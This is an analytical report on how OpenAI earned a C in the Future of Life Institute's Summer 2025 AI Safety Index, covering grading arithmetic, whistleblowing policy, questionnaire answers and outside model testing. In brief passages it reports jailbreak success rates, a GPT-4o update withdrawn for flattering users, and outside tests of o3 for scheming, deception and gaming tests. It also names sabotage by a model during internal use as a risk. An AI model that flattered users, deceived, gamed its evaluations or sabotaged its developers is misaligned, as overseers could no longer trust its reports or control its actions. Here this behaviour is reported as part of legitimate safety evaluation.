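# OpenAI's C grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Summer 2025

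## How the index grades companies, and OpenAI's two grades

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Outside experts read a file of evidence on each company and grade the company in six areas, and the average is its overall grade. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, came out on 11 December 2024. The second, the Summer 2025 edition, is titled *AI Safety Index* and came out on 17 July 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got a D+ in the first edition and a C in the second, moving from third place to second, ahead of Google DeepMind and behind Anthropic.

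FLI also does advocacy. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk helped fund FLI's early AI work, giving $10 million for research grants in 2015. He co-founded OpenAI that year, but later broke with it and started a competitor, xAI, which FLI also grades.

The reviewers assign the grades, but FLI chooses the reviewers, companies, questions and evidence, so its views can influence what counts as good conduct. For example, a company earns credit for supporting AI regulation and loses marks for lobbying against it, even if it sincerely thinks a given bill is bad policy.

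The index's stated purpose is to give companies an incentive to behave better by making their practices visible and easy to compare. For each company, FLI lists changes that would raise its next score "with relatively modest effort". FLI therefore hopes grades will rise, but a rise may reflect changes in the grading method as well as in the company's practices.

### From evidence to a letter

For the Summer 2025 edition, FLI picked seven companies by the performance of their best released models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firms Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Between 24 March and 24 June 2025, it gathered evidence on 33 indicators, each a specific practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Most of the evidence came from public material: model cards (the technical reports that companies release with a new model), research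 papers, policy documents, test results and press reports. FLI also e-mailed the companies a voluntary 34-question questionnaire on 28 May, due on 17 June, and OpenAI was one of three that answered.

The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment: how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
- Current Harms: how the released models do on safety tests and under attack, plus watermarking and user privacy.
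- Safety Frameworks: the company's published rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, supplied the analysis here.
- Existential Safety: plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people.
- Governance and Accountability: legal structure, whistleblowing and lobbying.
- Information Sharing: how openly the company tells outsiders about its models, its incidents and the risks it sees.

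On 24 June FLI sent the evidence to six reviewers, who had until 9 July to grade it. Four of them are academics working on machine learning: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Jessica Newman directs an AI security programme at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

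Reviewers graded each company against a written standard for each domain, rather than ranking the companies against one another. In Risk Assessment, an A means very high confidence that the company would detect a dangerous capability in time to prevent significant harm, and a C means "moderate confidence with concerning gaps". Every company can therefore fail, and in 2025 none did better than a C+ overall. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can let the one they think matters most decide the grade. One reviewer of the safety frameworks gave particular weight to who holds power inside the company, reasoning that good risk analysis is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

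The rest is arithmetic. Letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, with steps of about a third for pluses and minuses. The average of the reviewers' grades gives the domain score, and the plain average of the six domain scores gives the overall score. For OpenAI:

2.2 (Risk Assessment) + 3.0 (Current Harms) + 2.0 (Safety Frameworks) + 0.67 (Existential Safety) + 1.7 (Governance and Accountability) + 3.0 (Information Sharing) = 12.57

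Dividing 12.57 by six gives 2.095, which rounds to 2.10. The scorecards give each score the highest letter whose value it reaches. Anthropic's 2.64, for example, is a C+, though it is closer to a B−. OpenAI's score was a tenth of a point above the minimum for a C. If OpenAI had received a C+ instead of a B in Information Sharing, its overall score would have been 1.98, a C−.

Weighting all domains equally is also a judgement, and it helps OpenAI. The domain that includes watermarks and chatbot privacy counts as much as the one that covers the company's whole plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. OpenAI's two Bs are in Current Harms and Information Sharing. Its grades in the other four domains average 1.64, which would be a D+.

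### Where the rise came from

The 2024 edition calculated the overall score from the domain scores in the same way, so the two sets of domain scores can be compared. The last column divides each domain's change by six to show how much it raised or lowered the overall score.

| Domain (2025 name) | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Change | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2.10 (C) | 2.2 (C) | +0.10 | +0.02 |
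| Current Harms | 1.68 (D+) | 3.0 (B) | +1.32 | +0.22 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.90 (D−) | 2.0 (C) | +1.10 | +0.18 |
| Existential Safety | 0.93 (D−) | 0.67 (F) | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.43 (D+) | 1.7 (C−) | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Information Sharing | 0.88 (D−) | 3.0 (B) | +2.12 | +0.35 |
| Overall | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | +0.78 | |

Information Sharing accounted for 0.35 of the 0.78-point increase in OpenAI's overall score, or about 45%. Current Harms and Safety Frameworks accounted for nearly all of the rest. Risk Assessment barely changed, Governance and Accountability changed slightly, and Existential Safety fell to an F.

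### Whether the two editions are comparable

Only partly. FLI changed a good deal between December and July:

- It cut the indicators from 42 to 33. Among those it dropped were carbon offsets, military uses, terms of service and compliance with public commitments. New ones cover how hard a company pushes a model to reveal dangerous abilities, and whether anyone independent reviews the company's own tests. Whistleblowing went from one indicator out of ten in its domain to three out of five.
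- It turned a domain called Transparency and Communication into Information Sharing, and moved lobbying out of it into Governance and Accountability.
- It shortened the questionnaire from 85 questions to 34 and aimed it at areas where companies disclose little, such as whistleblowing and outside testing.
- The panel went from seven members to six. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, stepped back for lack of time, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh paused because of a family emergency, and Hadfield-Menell joined.
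- It rewrote the grading scales. In Risk Assessment, for instance, a C in 2024 stood for a serious effort with notable limitations, which describes how hard a company tried. The 2025 wording is about how likely the tests are to catch something.

The panel change is probably the least important of these, since five people served on both panels. If four people grade a domain and one of them grades a full letter lower than the person they replaced, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, though, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

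The other changes could matter a lot. The scores of the other companies that FLI graded both times can give a rough sense of how much, since a change in how FLI grades should affect them too.

| Company | Overall 2024 | Overall 2025 | Change | Change in Information Sharing | Change in Current Harms | Change in Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | +0.78 | +2.12 | +1.32 | +1.10 |
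| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | +0.51 | +2.07 | −0.03 | +0.48 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | +0.48 | +0.07 | +0.50 | +1.15 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | +0.41 | +1.00 | +0.47 | +1.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | +0.21 | +1.87 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| Zhipu AI | 1.11 | 0.62 | −0.49 | −1.17 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

OpenAI's score rose the most, by 0.78, but every company outside China rose. The other four gained 0.40 on average, so OpenAI's Western competitors shared very roughly half of its gain. This comparison is a crude control. Some of the shared gain surely reflects real improvement, because Meta and xAI had no published safety framework in 2024 and each had one by mid-2025 (a draft, in xAI's case). The three domains that drove OpenAI's rise differ considerably on this comparison.

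OpenAI's gain in Information Sharing seems to come mostly from a change in the grading criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gained about as much, and neither filled in the questionnaire in either edition. The most likely cause is the removal of lobbying from this domain's criteria. Under the Future of Life Institute's 2024 scale, opposing safety regulation was part of the definition of a D, and actively trying to block it was part of the definition of an F. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2025 that lobbying counted against it in a different domain.

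In 2024, FLI also lowered grades in this domain for companies that did not engage with the questionnaire, and OpenAI had declined to take part. The main text describes the deduction as one grade "step", but the grading sheet describes it as one grade "point". Ending the deduction added about 0.05 to OpenAI's overall score if FLI had deducted a step, or about 0.17 if it had deducted a point.

OpenAI got credit under some of the new indicators for things it was already doing. One of these indicators covers publishing a detailed account of how a company wants its models to behave, which OpenAI first did in May 2024. Another covers reports on misuse, which OpenAI had been issuing since February 2024. Both practices predate the index's first edition, which had no indicator for either.

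In Current Harms, by contrast, OpenAI gained 1.32 while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores stayed flat, so a more generous scale cannot explain the rise. The OpenAI model under test had changed. Two benchmarks, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, appear in both editions. AIR-Bench, from Stanford University, measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.63 in 2024, and its newer o3 scored 0.85 in 2025, the best result of any company. Over the same period, Anthropic's score fell from 0.93 to 0.82 and Google DeepMind's from 0.82 to 0.74. OpenAI made no such gain on TrustLLM, which also covers areas such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.61, and its two rivals' scores fell by about as much. The 2025 average included two more categories, ethics and robustness, so the fall itself means little, but OpenAI barely narrowed the gap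 with its rivals.

Most of OpenAI's gain in this domain still looks real, but the D+ of 2024 probably underrated the best model OpenAI had at the time, so some of the later improvement had probably already happened. In 2024 FLI listed o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship, but AIR-Bench and both of the jailbreaking tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) had results only for the older GPT-4o. On one of those tests GPT-4o had 67 violations, against 16 for Anthropic's model and 8 for Google DeepMind's. In a later test by the networking company Cisco, which FLI included in the 2025 evidence, automated attacks succeeded on 86% of harmful prompts with GPT-4o and on 26% with o1-preview.

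Safety Frameworks falls in between. OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework with a second version, and its gain of 1.10 was well above those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had also published frameworks before the first edition. But the scale also got easier. In 2024 a C required some external mechanism that encourages the company to comply with its own framework, while in 2025 it required only that the framework prevent catastrophic risks with a moderate degree of confidence. SaferAI's ratings, which the reviewers had, were much lower than a C suggests, at 34% for OpenAI, 36% for Anthropic and 22% for Google DeepMind.

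Governance and Accountability added little to OpenAI's total, but the domain changed so much that this small gain may be the net of larger gains and losses. The addition of lobbying hurt OpenAI, while the new weight on whistleblowing helped because OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy. Anthropic and xAI gained the most in this domain, 1.28 each. Reviewers credited Anthropic's partial endorsement of SB 1047 and public support for the bill from xAI's chief executive, Musk.

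OpenAI's second place is more reliable than the size of its rise, because the reviewers graded all seven companies in the same weeks on the same scales. Its rank also doesn't depend on Information Sharing, the reshaped domain. Without that domain, OpenAI averages 1.91 and Google DeepMind 1.51 in 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind led on the same five domains, 1.64 to 1.41.

### The limits FLI admits

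FLI is fairly open about the limits of its method. The evidence is mainly public, and companies decide what to publish, so reviewers often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just doesn't disclose what it does. FLI chose indicators for which evidence exists, which leaves out some important practices. It gives the example of security around model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model themselves. Safety culture may also count for too little because it is hard to observe.

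FLI also describes its method as "rather Western-centric" because it values self-regulation and disclosure, which Chinese corporate culture does not value as highly and Chinese law makes less necessary. This is a reason to give Zhipu AI's fall little weight, and it is why the average gain above excludes the company. FLI adds that six reviewers cannot cover every relevant field, and that letting them weight indicators as they like may make the grades inconsistent.

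The most serious limit for OpenAI is that FLI cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are truthful. This matters less in Current Harms, where outsiders ran most of the tests. It matters more for OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations, since no company in the index had commissioned an independent review of its evaluations. Published policies fall in between, because anyone can read them but few people outside the company can see whether managers follow them.

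## The published whistleblowing policy

FLI ranked OpenAI second for several reasons, the first being that it was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy, which sets out who may report concerns, about what, to whom, and with what protection. FLI advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs too.

These rules matter because employees often know of problems that outsiders cannot find. The US legislators Warren and Trahan give an example in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and journalists covered the story.

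### How the policy came to be public

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees promised not to criticise the company, and OpenAI could cancel the vested (already earned) equity of anyone who broke the promise. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its 2024 edition that this equity was worth millions of dollars, that the promise had no end date, and that people who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known of the practice, though leaked paperwork bore his signature.

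In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter called "Right to Warn", together with two people from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four things they wanted from AI companies:

- not enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
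- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with workers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they argued that the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that they made workers give up their right to whistleblower compensation, in violation of federal law. The complaint was still pending when FLI compiled the Summer 2025 edition.

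OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024. In its key findings, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that OpenAI did so only after media reports had revealed "the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses". Those clauses were in OpenAI's exit agreements, as FLI correctly states in its appendix, and the whistleblowing policy has no such clauses. Given the timing, FLI is probably right that the scandal led OpenAI to publish the policy.

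### What the policy provides

The version FLI credited is three pages long. It applies to officers, employees and "extended workers", a term that includes contractors (OpenAI, 2024). It does not mention former employees, whom the exit agreements had bound.

Staff can report financial wrongdoing, security and privacy breaches, harassment, conflicts of interest and other violations of law or company policy. They can go to their manager, the human resources or legal teams, or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that OpenAI launched in April 2024. Only the Integrity Line offers anonymity, and the policy forbids staff from trying to find out who used it. OpenAI promises to keep named reports confidential "to the extent possible". Anyone who retaliates against a person for a good-faith report can be fired, even if the concern proves unfounded.

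OpenAI states that it does not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC, the labour regulators or any other agency that enforces the law, but the policy has no explicit exception to non-disclosure agreements. This statement addresses the central charge in the SEC complaint, but not the letter's requests about speaking in public. OpenAI (2026) confirms on its page about the policy that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

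The policy's largest gap concerns AI safety, which is reportable only where someone has violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. Complaints about business decisions, including research plans and product launches, go to the team that oversees the subject. If an engineer thought a model was too dangerous to release, but releasing it would break no rule, the complaint would probably go to people who had helped make the decision.

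The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, reviewed the policy with outside experts. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises the large role of the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, and doubts that employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court. American employers usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will, and an internal policy does not normally override it. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law protecting financial whistleblowers, does not shield people from retaliation if they report internally but not to the SEC. AIWI added that these criticisms do not show that OpenAI's system is weaker than its competitors', since they had not published theirs.

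### How FLI scored it

Three indicators in the Summer 2025 edition deal with whistleblowing: how much of a company's policy is public, the quality of that policy, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. OpenAI got the label "Full Policy Public" on the first indicator, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments.

For the quality indicator, FLI rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of them from international standards, chiefly ISO 37002, a guideline for running whistleblowing systems, and added some specific to AI. AIWI, then called OAISIS, supported this research, so its later review is not a fully separate check on FLI's. The overall score is the average of five part scores:

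| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind | ISO 37002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 6.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| Protection from retaliation | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| Investigation | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| System governance | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | n/a |
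| Overall | 3.56 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 1.54 | 8.35 |

DeepSeek and Zhipu AI scored zero throughout. OpenAI's 3.56 was the highest of the seven companies, but less than half of what FLI gave the ISO standard. The standard has no score for AI-specific provisions, and the gap is slightly wider on the other four parts, where OpenAI averages about 3.4.

OpenAI scored 10 for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other securely. It scored zero on ten of the 29 items. OpenAI had set no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the outcome, and it offered no right of appeal. It also scored zero for protecting people who go to the media as a last resort, monitoring for retaliation after a case closes, training staff, and measuring whether the system works.

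FLI gave zero wherever it had no information, so a company with an excellent but secret policy would have scored badly. OpenAI led partly because it had published its policy. xAI was the exception because it described its unpublished policy in the questionnaire, and it got the highest score for AI-specific provisions.

Later scores suggest that missing information made a big difference. The middle column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the index's next edition, Winter 2025.

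| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic ignored the Summer 2025 questionnaire but answered the next one. Both scores roughly doubled or better, and Google DeepMind moved just ahead of OpenAI without publishing a policy. Some of this rise came from more generous scoring, since OpenAI's score also rose by 1.24 even though its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) still link to the October 2024 text. Its score for information about outside reporting, for example, went from 7 to 10. Google DeepMind gained 3.36 and Anthropic 2.26, so subtracting OpenAI's gain still leaves most of Google DeepMind's and nearly half of Anthropic's. OpenAI's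 first place in Summer 2025 is therefore good evidence that outsiders could examine its policy more easily than anyone else's, but weak evidence that it had the best policy.

FLI's evidence on how OpenAI had treated people who spoke up was mostly unfavourable. Besides the exit agreements, it included the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who says OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for sending board members a memo about security gaps. OpenAI says it fired him for leaking confidential information. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that some colleagues thought speaking up had "big costs", though he believed people usually overestimate them. FLI listed no whistleblowing case from after the policy was published, so its evidence doesn't directly show how well the policy works.

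### Whether OpenAI had done anything new

OpenAI published the policy about two months before FLI gave the company a D+ in the first edition of the index. The file name contains "202410", each page is marked "v.10.2024", and AIWI also dates the publication to October 2024. FLI kept gathering evidence for that edition until 27 November.

That edition had a single indicator for whistleblower protection and non-disparagement agreements, which was not scored separately. OpenAI's entry covered its plan for an anonymous hotline, the exit agreements and their removal, Altman's apology, the "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint, but not the new policy. Some reviewers may have known about the policy, and FLI let them draw on their own knowledge, but the evidence they were given was mostly about the scandal.

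In 2025, FLI therefore credited OpenAI for a policy it had already published when it got the D+. FLI had since found the policy and created two indicators under which it earned credit. Publishing the policy was an improvement on OpenAI's position in May 2024, but it does not show that OpenAI became safer between the two editions.

The policy's exact effect on the overall grade can't be calculated because the indicators have no fixed weights. Even with the policy, OpenAI got a C− in Governance and Accountability. If the policy raised that domain grade by a full letter, which seems like a generous guess, it added 0.17 to the overall score. Without it, OpenAI would have had about 1.93, a C−. If the policy raised the domain grade by only a third of a letter, it added 0.06, and OpenAI would still have gotten a C without it.

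### Policies published since

Two weeks after the Summer 2025 edition came out, AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. On the campaign page, *AI Companies*, AIWI says that firms such as the chip-equipment maker ASML, Heineken and Tata Steel already publish theirs. AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive and how many of the people who make them later leave. No major AI company, including OpenAI, did this. AIWI accepts that a published policy can still be bad, but argues that publication at least lets outsiders find the flaws.

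The campaign focuses on internal channels because most people try them first. Three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had initially raised the problem inside their organisation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. A bad internal system can therefore hurt a lot of people, although the retaliation figure does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, since most whistleblowers start there.

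In December 2025, Anthropic became the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, shortly after Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that it was about to. The policy covers only violations of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not released. But Anthropic committed to monitoring and reviewing how well its reporting system works, a commitment no other leading AI company had made publicly.

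OpenAI replaced its whistleblowing policy with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the old policy, but OpenAI said it was already working on a revision. A Californian law, SB 53, had also just taken effect. It requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and the new policy refers to the law.

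The revision closes much of the gap on AI safety. OpenAI (2026) now accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, even if no one has broken a rule. The compliance team reviews such concerns with experts and can pass them to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to outside authorities without informing the company. An appendix for the European Union extends protection to former employees and, in limited circumstances, to people who go to the media, as EU law requires.

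AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it found no right of appeal, no public reporting on results and no clear proof that the compliance team is independent. It also noted that SB 53 calls for monthly updates to the whistleblower, which the policy does not promise.

AIWI praised the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and, barring exceptional circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. But the deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For an AI safety concern that involves no misconduct, OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised it when the review is over, but sets no time limit. It also states that this review is not a formal investigation.

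By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine companies with a public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Meta's policy was available only to the people it covers. OpenAI's quality score had risen to 5.4, with full marks for both deadlines, but was now slightly below Anthropic's 5.7 and Google DeepMind's 5.6. Part of the gap looks like an error, because FLI lowered OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting from 10 a year earlier to zero, although the new policy explicitly offers it. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's quality score to about 5.6.

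## The questionnaire and the other practices that earned credit

FLI also gave OpenAI credit for answering its questionnaire. OpenAI had declined to do so in 2024 and was the only company that started answering in 2025. xAI and Zhipu AI answered in both years. FLI says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to public documents in 2024 and did not respond in 2025. DeepSeek, which FLI had not graded before, did not respond either.

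FLI counts 34 questions in the 2025 questionnaire, though the headings in the published version add up to 33. Of these, 15 covered whistleblowing, six covered outside testing before release, three covered how companies use their own models internally, and nine covered safety teams, safety frameworks and emergency plans. Most questions were multiple-choice, and companies could skip any of them. FLI published the answers in full after the grading.

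### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

The most informative answers are the ones that made OpenAI look worse, since it had little reason to invent them. It told the Future of Life Institute that:

- outside evaluators finished testing o3, its flagship model at the time, only after many teams inside OpenAI already had access to it
- it had no written policy of telling the authorities if a model exceeded the level of risk at which its own rules forbid release
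- it was still putting its safety framework into practice
- it had not trained o3 further on dangerous tasks, such as designing biological agents, to see how capable it could become

OpenAI defended the last of these. It had tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, without safety training and filters, and considered this enough for a model whose weights it does not release. FLI thinks companies should do the extra training anyway, because someone could steal or leak the weights.

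OpenAI avoided several other questions. FLI asked for the name, mission and size of each safety research team, and OpenAI replied only that it had "multiple teams". Even xAI reported three people on one team and one on another. The omission matters because FLI's first recommendation to OpenAI was to rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost. FLI also asked whether OpenAI logs and monitors its employees' use of its models. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, which was about the safeguards it would need for "Critical" models, the highest risk level in its framework. It had no such models, so its answer gave no information about how it supervised the ones it did have.

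OpenAI ticked none of the listed emergency measures and described its own instead. It said it could withdraw a model worldwide and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It did not say whether it had held a live emergency drill in the past year, one of the listed measures.

Two of OpenAI's answers overstated its practices. It ticked a box saying that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken, but the policy in force at the time had no such provision. It also answered "yes" when asked whether it had released the same version of o3 that went through the final safety tests. It explained that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Zhipu AI made a bigger error, claiming to have published a safety framework when FLI could find none.

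### How much answering counted

Answering the questionnaire probably had little effect on OpenAI's overall grade. It was one of six indicators in the Information Sharing domain, where Zhipu AI answered and still got a D. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer, but Anthropic got an A−, the best grade in the domain, and Google DeepMind got a B, the same as OpenAI. If answering raised OpenAI's domain grade by a third of a letter, it added about 0.05 to the overall score, and OpenAI would still have received a C without it.

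The answers could also help or hurt a company in other domains, depending on what it disclosed. For example, FLI copied OpenAI's account of its outside testing into the evidence for Risk Assessment and used the whistleblowing answers in Governance and Accountability.

OpenAI soon lost this distinction. Five of nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the Summer 2026 edition: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. For the first time, xAI did not answer. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but participation has clearly grown.

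### Testing o3 for dangerous capabilities

FLI praised OpenAI for testing a helpful-only version of o3. An ordinary model may refuse to help with a weapon even though it is able to, so testing it can miss an ability that someone could use by getting around the safety training. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind did not report doing so, and FLI advised it to start.

OpenAI tested o3 in three areas:

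- **Biology and chemistry:** long questions about making biological threats, plus problems in virology and laboratory work, with human experts and other models for comparison.
- **Cyberattacks:** 100 hacking challenges, from high-school to professional level, and two simulated attacks on a realistic network. o3 got 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, while Anthropic gave its model 30. More attempts give a better idea of what a persistent attacker could achieve.
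- **AI self-improvement:** five tests of AI research and programming, including OpenAI's own interview questions for research engineers.

The Future of Life Institute rated the detail in OpenAI's reporting as moderate for the first two areas and moderate to high for the third. It rated Anthropic's as high in all three. OpenAI wrote 16 pages about these tests, Anthropic 36 and Google DeepMind eight.

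Little of this was new, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already recorded in the index's first edition that OpenAI tested o1-preview without its safeguards. FLI had also listed studies in which biology experts worked with o1-preview for a week and 44 people with PhDs compared the model's answers with experts' answers. It found no comparable human trial for o3. OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment was a C in both editions, which fits this mixed record.

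### The outside evaluators and their terms

Outside testing did expand. For o1-preview, FLI had named two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research. For o3 it named five:

| Evaluator | What it tested | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological capabilities | No details |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities, and an early version of the safeguards | No details |
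| METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do unaided | Autonomous capabilities, and gaming tests instead of doing the task | METR's own report |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Scheming and strategic deception | A summary of less than a page and three pages of results |
| Pattern Labs, a security firm | Three kinds of cyberattack | A summary of less than a page |

No other company disclosed as much about outside testing as OpenAI. Anthropic named the two government institutes and Apollo Research, and Google DeepMind said it had used outside testers but did not name them.

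OpenAI gave at least one evaluator access to a helpful-only or similarly unfiltered model, the third of five access levels in the questionnaire. The two higher levels were the ability to retrain the model and direct access to its internal workings. The longest test lasted between two and three weeks. Evaluators had a higher query limit than ordinary customers. OpenAI paid some of the private evaluators and said that payment did not depend on what they found.

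Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they had learned before the release. OpenAI also had the final say on which of their findings went into its own report on the model. The reviewers thought such agreements limit how much assurance outside tests can give. An evaluator with worrying results might not be able to tell anyone but OpenAI before the public got the model.

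OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran on the released model. FLI's summary for the reviewers left this out, which made the terms look slightly worse than they were, although the reviewers also had the full answers. This freedom is less useful than it sounds, because by then the model is already public and evaluators may no longer have access to a version without safeguards.

Testing before public release can protect the public, but it comes too late for risks that arise while staff are already using the model, such as theft or sabotage by the model. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI still completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and told the company to assess those risks before that internal use. OpenAI was the only company that disclosed the order of events, so the others may be no better.

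### The Model Spec and the misuse reports

In Information Sharing, the reviewers praised OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave. It sets broad objectives (such as helping the user and benefiting humanity), firm rules (such as protecting privacy), and defaults that users can change. It also ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page the model reads, has the least authority.

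The people who rate answers during training follow the document, and OpenAI trains its o-series models to reason about it before they reply. OpenAI also uses a set of test prompts to measure how well models comply, and it keeps a public history of changes to the document.

According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic had published anything similar to OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's "constitution" had 58 principles in about 1,200 words, and the public version dated from May 2023. The Model Spec was much more detailed and more current, with new versions in February and April 2025. It made OpenAI easier to hold to account, because a user who sees a model break a published rule can point to the rule. But OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI also kept its system prompts secret, so outsiders could not see the standing instructions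 it gave its models.

FLI also credited OpenAI's regular reports on people who misuse its models. These name the groups involved, describe their methods, such as phishing and covert political campaigns, and give the number of accounts OpenAI closed. FLI lists seven reports between February 2024 and June 2025, but two link to the same page about an Iranian operation, so there are at most six. That was still more than its competitors published, with FLI listing one each from Anthropic and Google. The reports can help other companies recognise the same attackers, but they cover only the misuse that OpenAI caught and chose to describe.

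### The safety benchmarks

OpenAI's B in Current Harms was the best grade in that domain, with a score of 3.0 against 2.8 for Anthropic and 2.5 for Google DeepMind. One reason was o3's score of 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford University benchmark that combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination and other harms. The table shows this result and two less favorable ones. Lower is better in the last column.

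| Company | HELM Safety | HarmBench (part of HELM Safety) | TrustLLM | Truthfulness (part of TrustLLM) | Successful attacks on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 2.46% |
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.45% |
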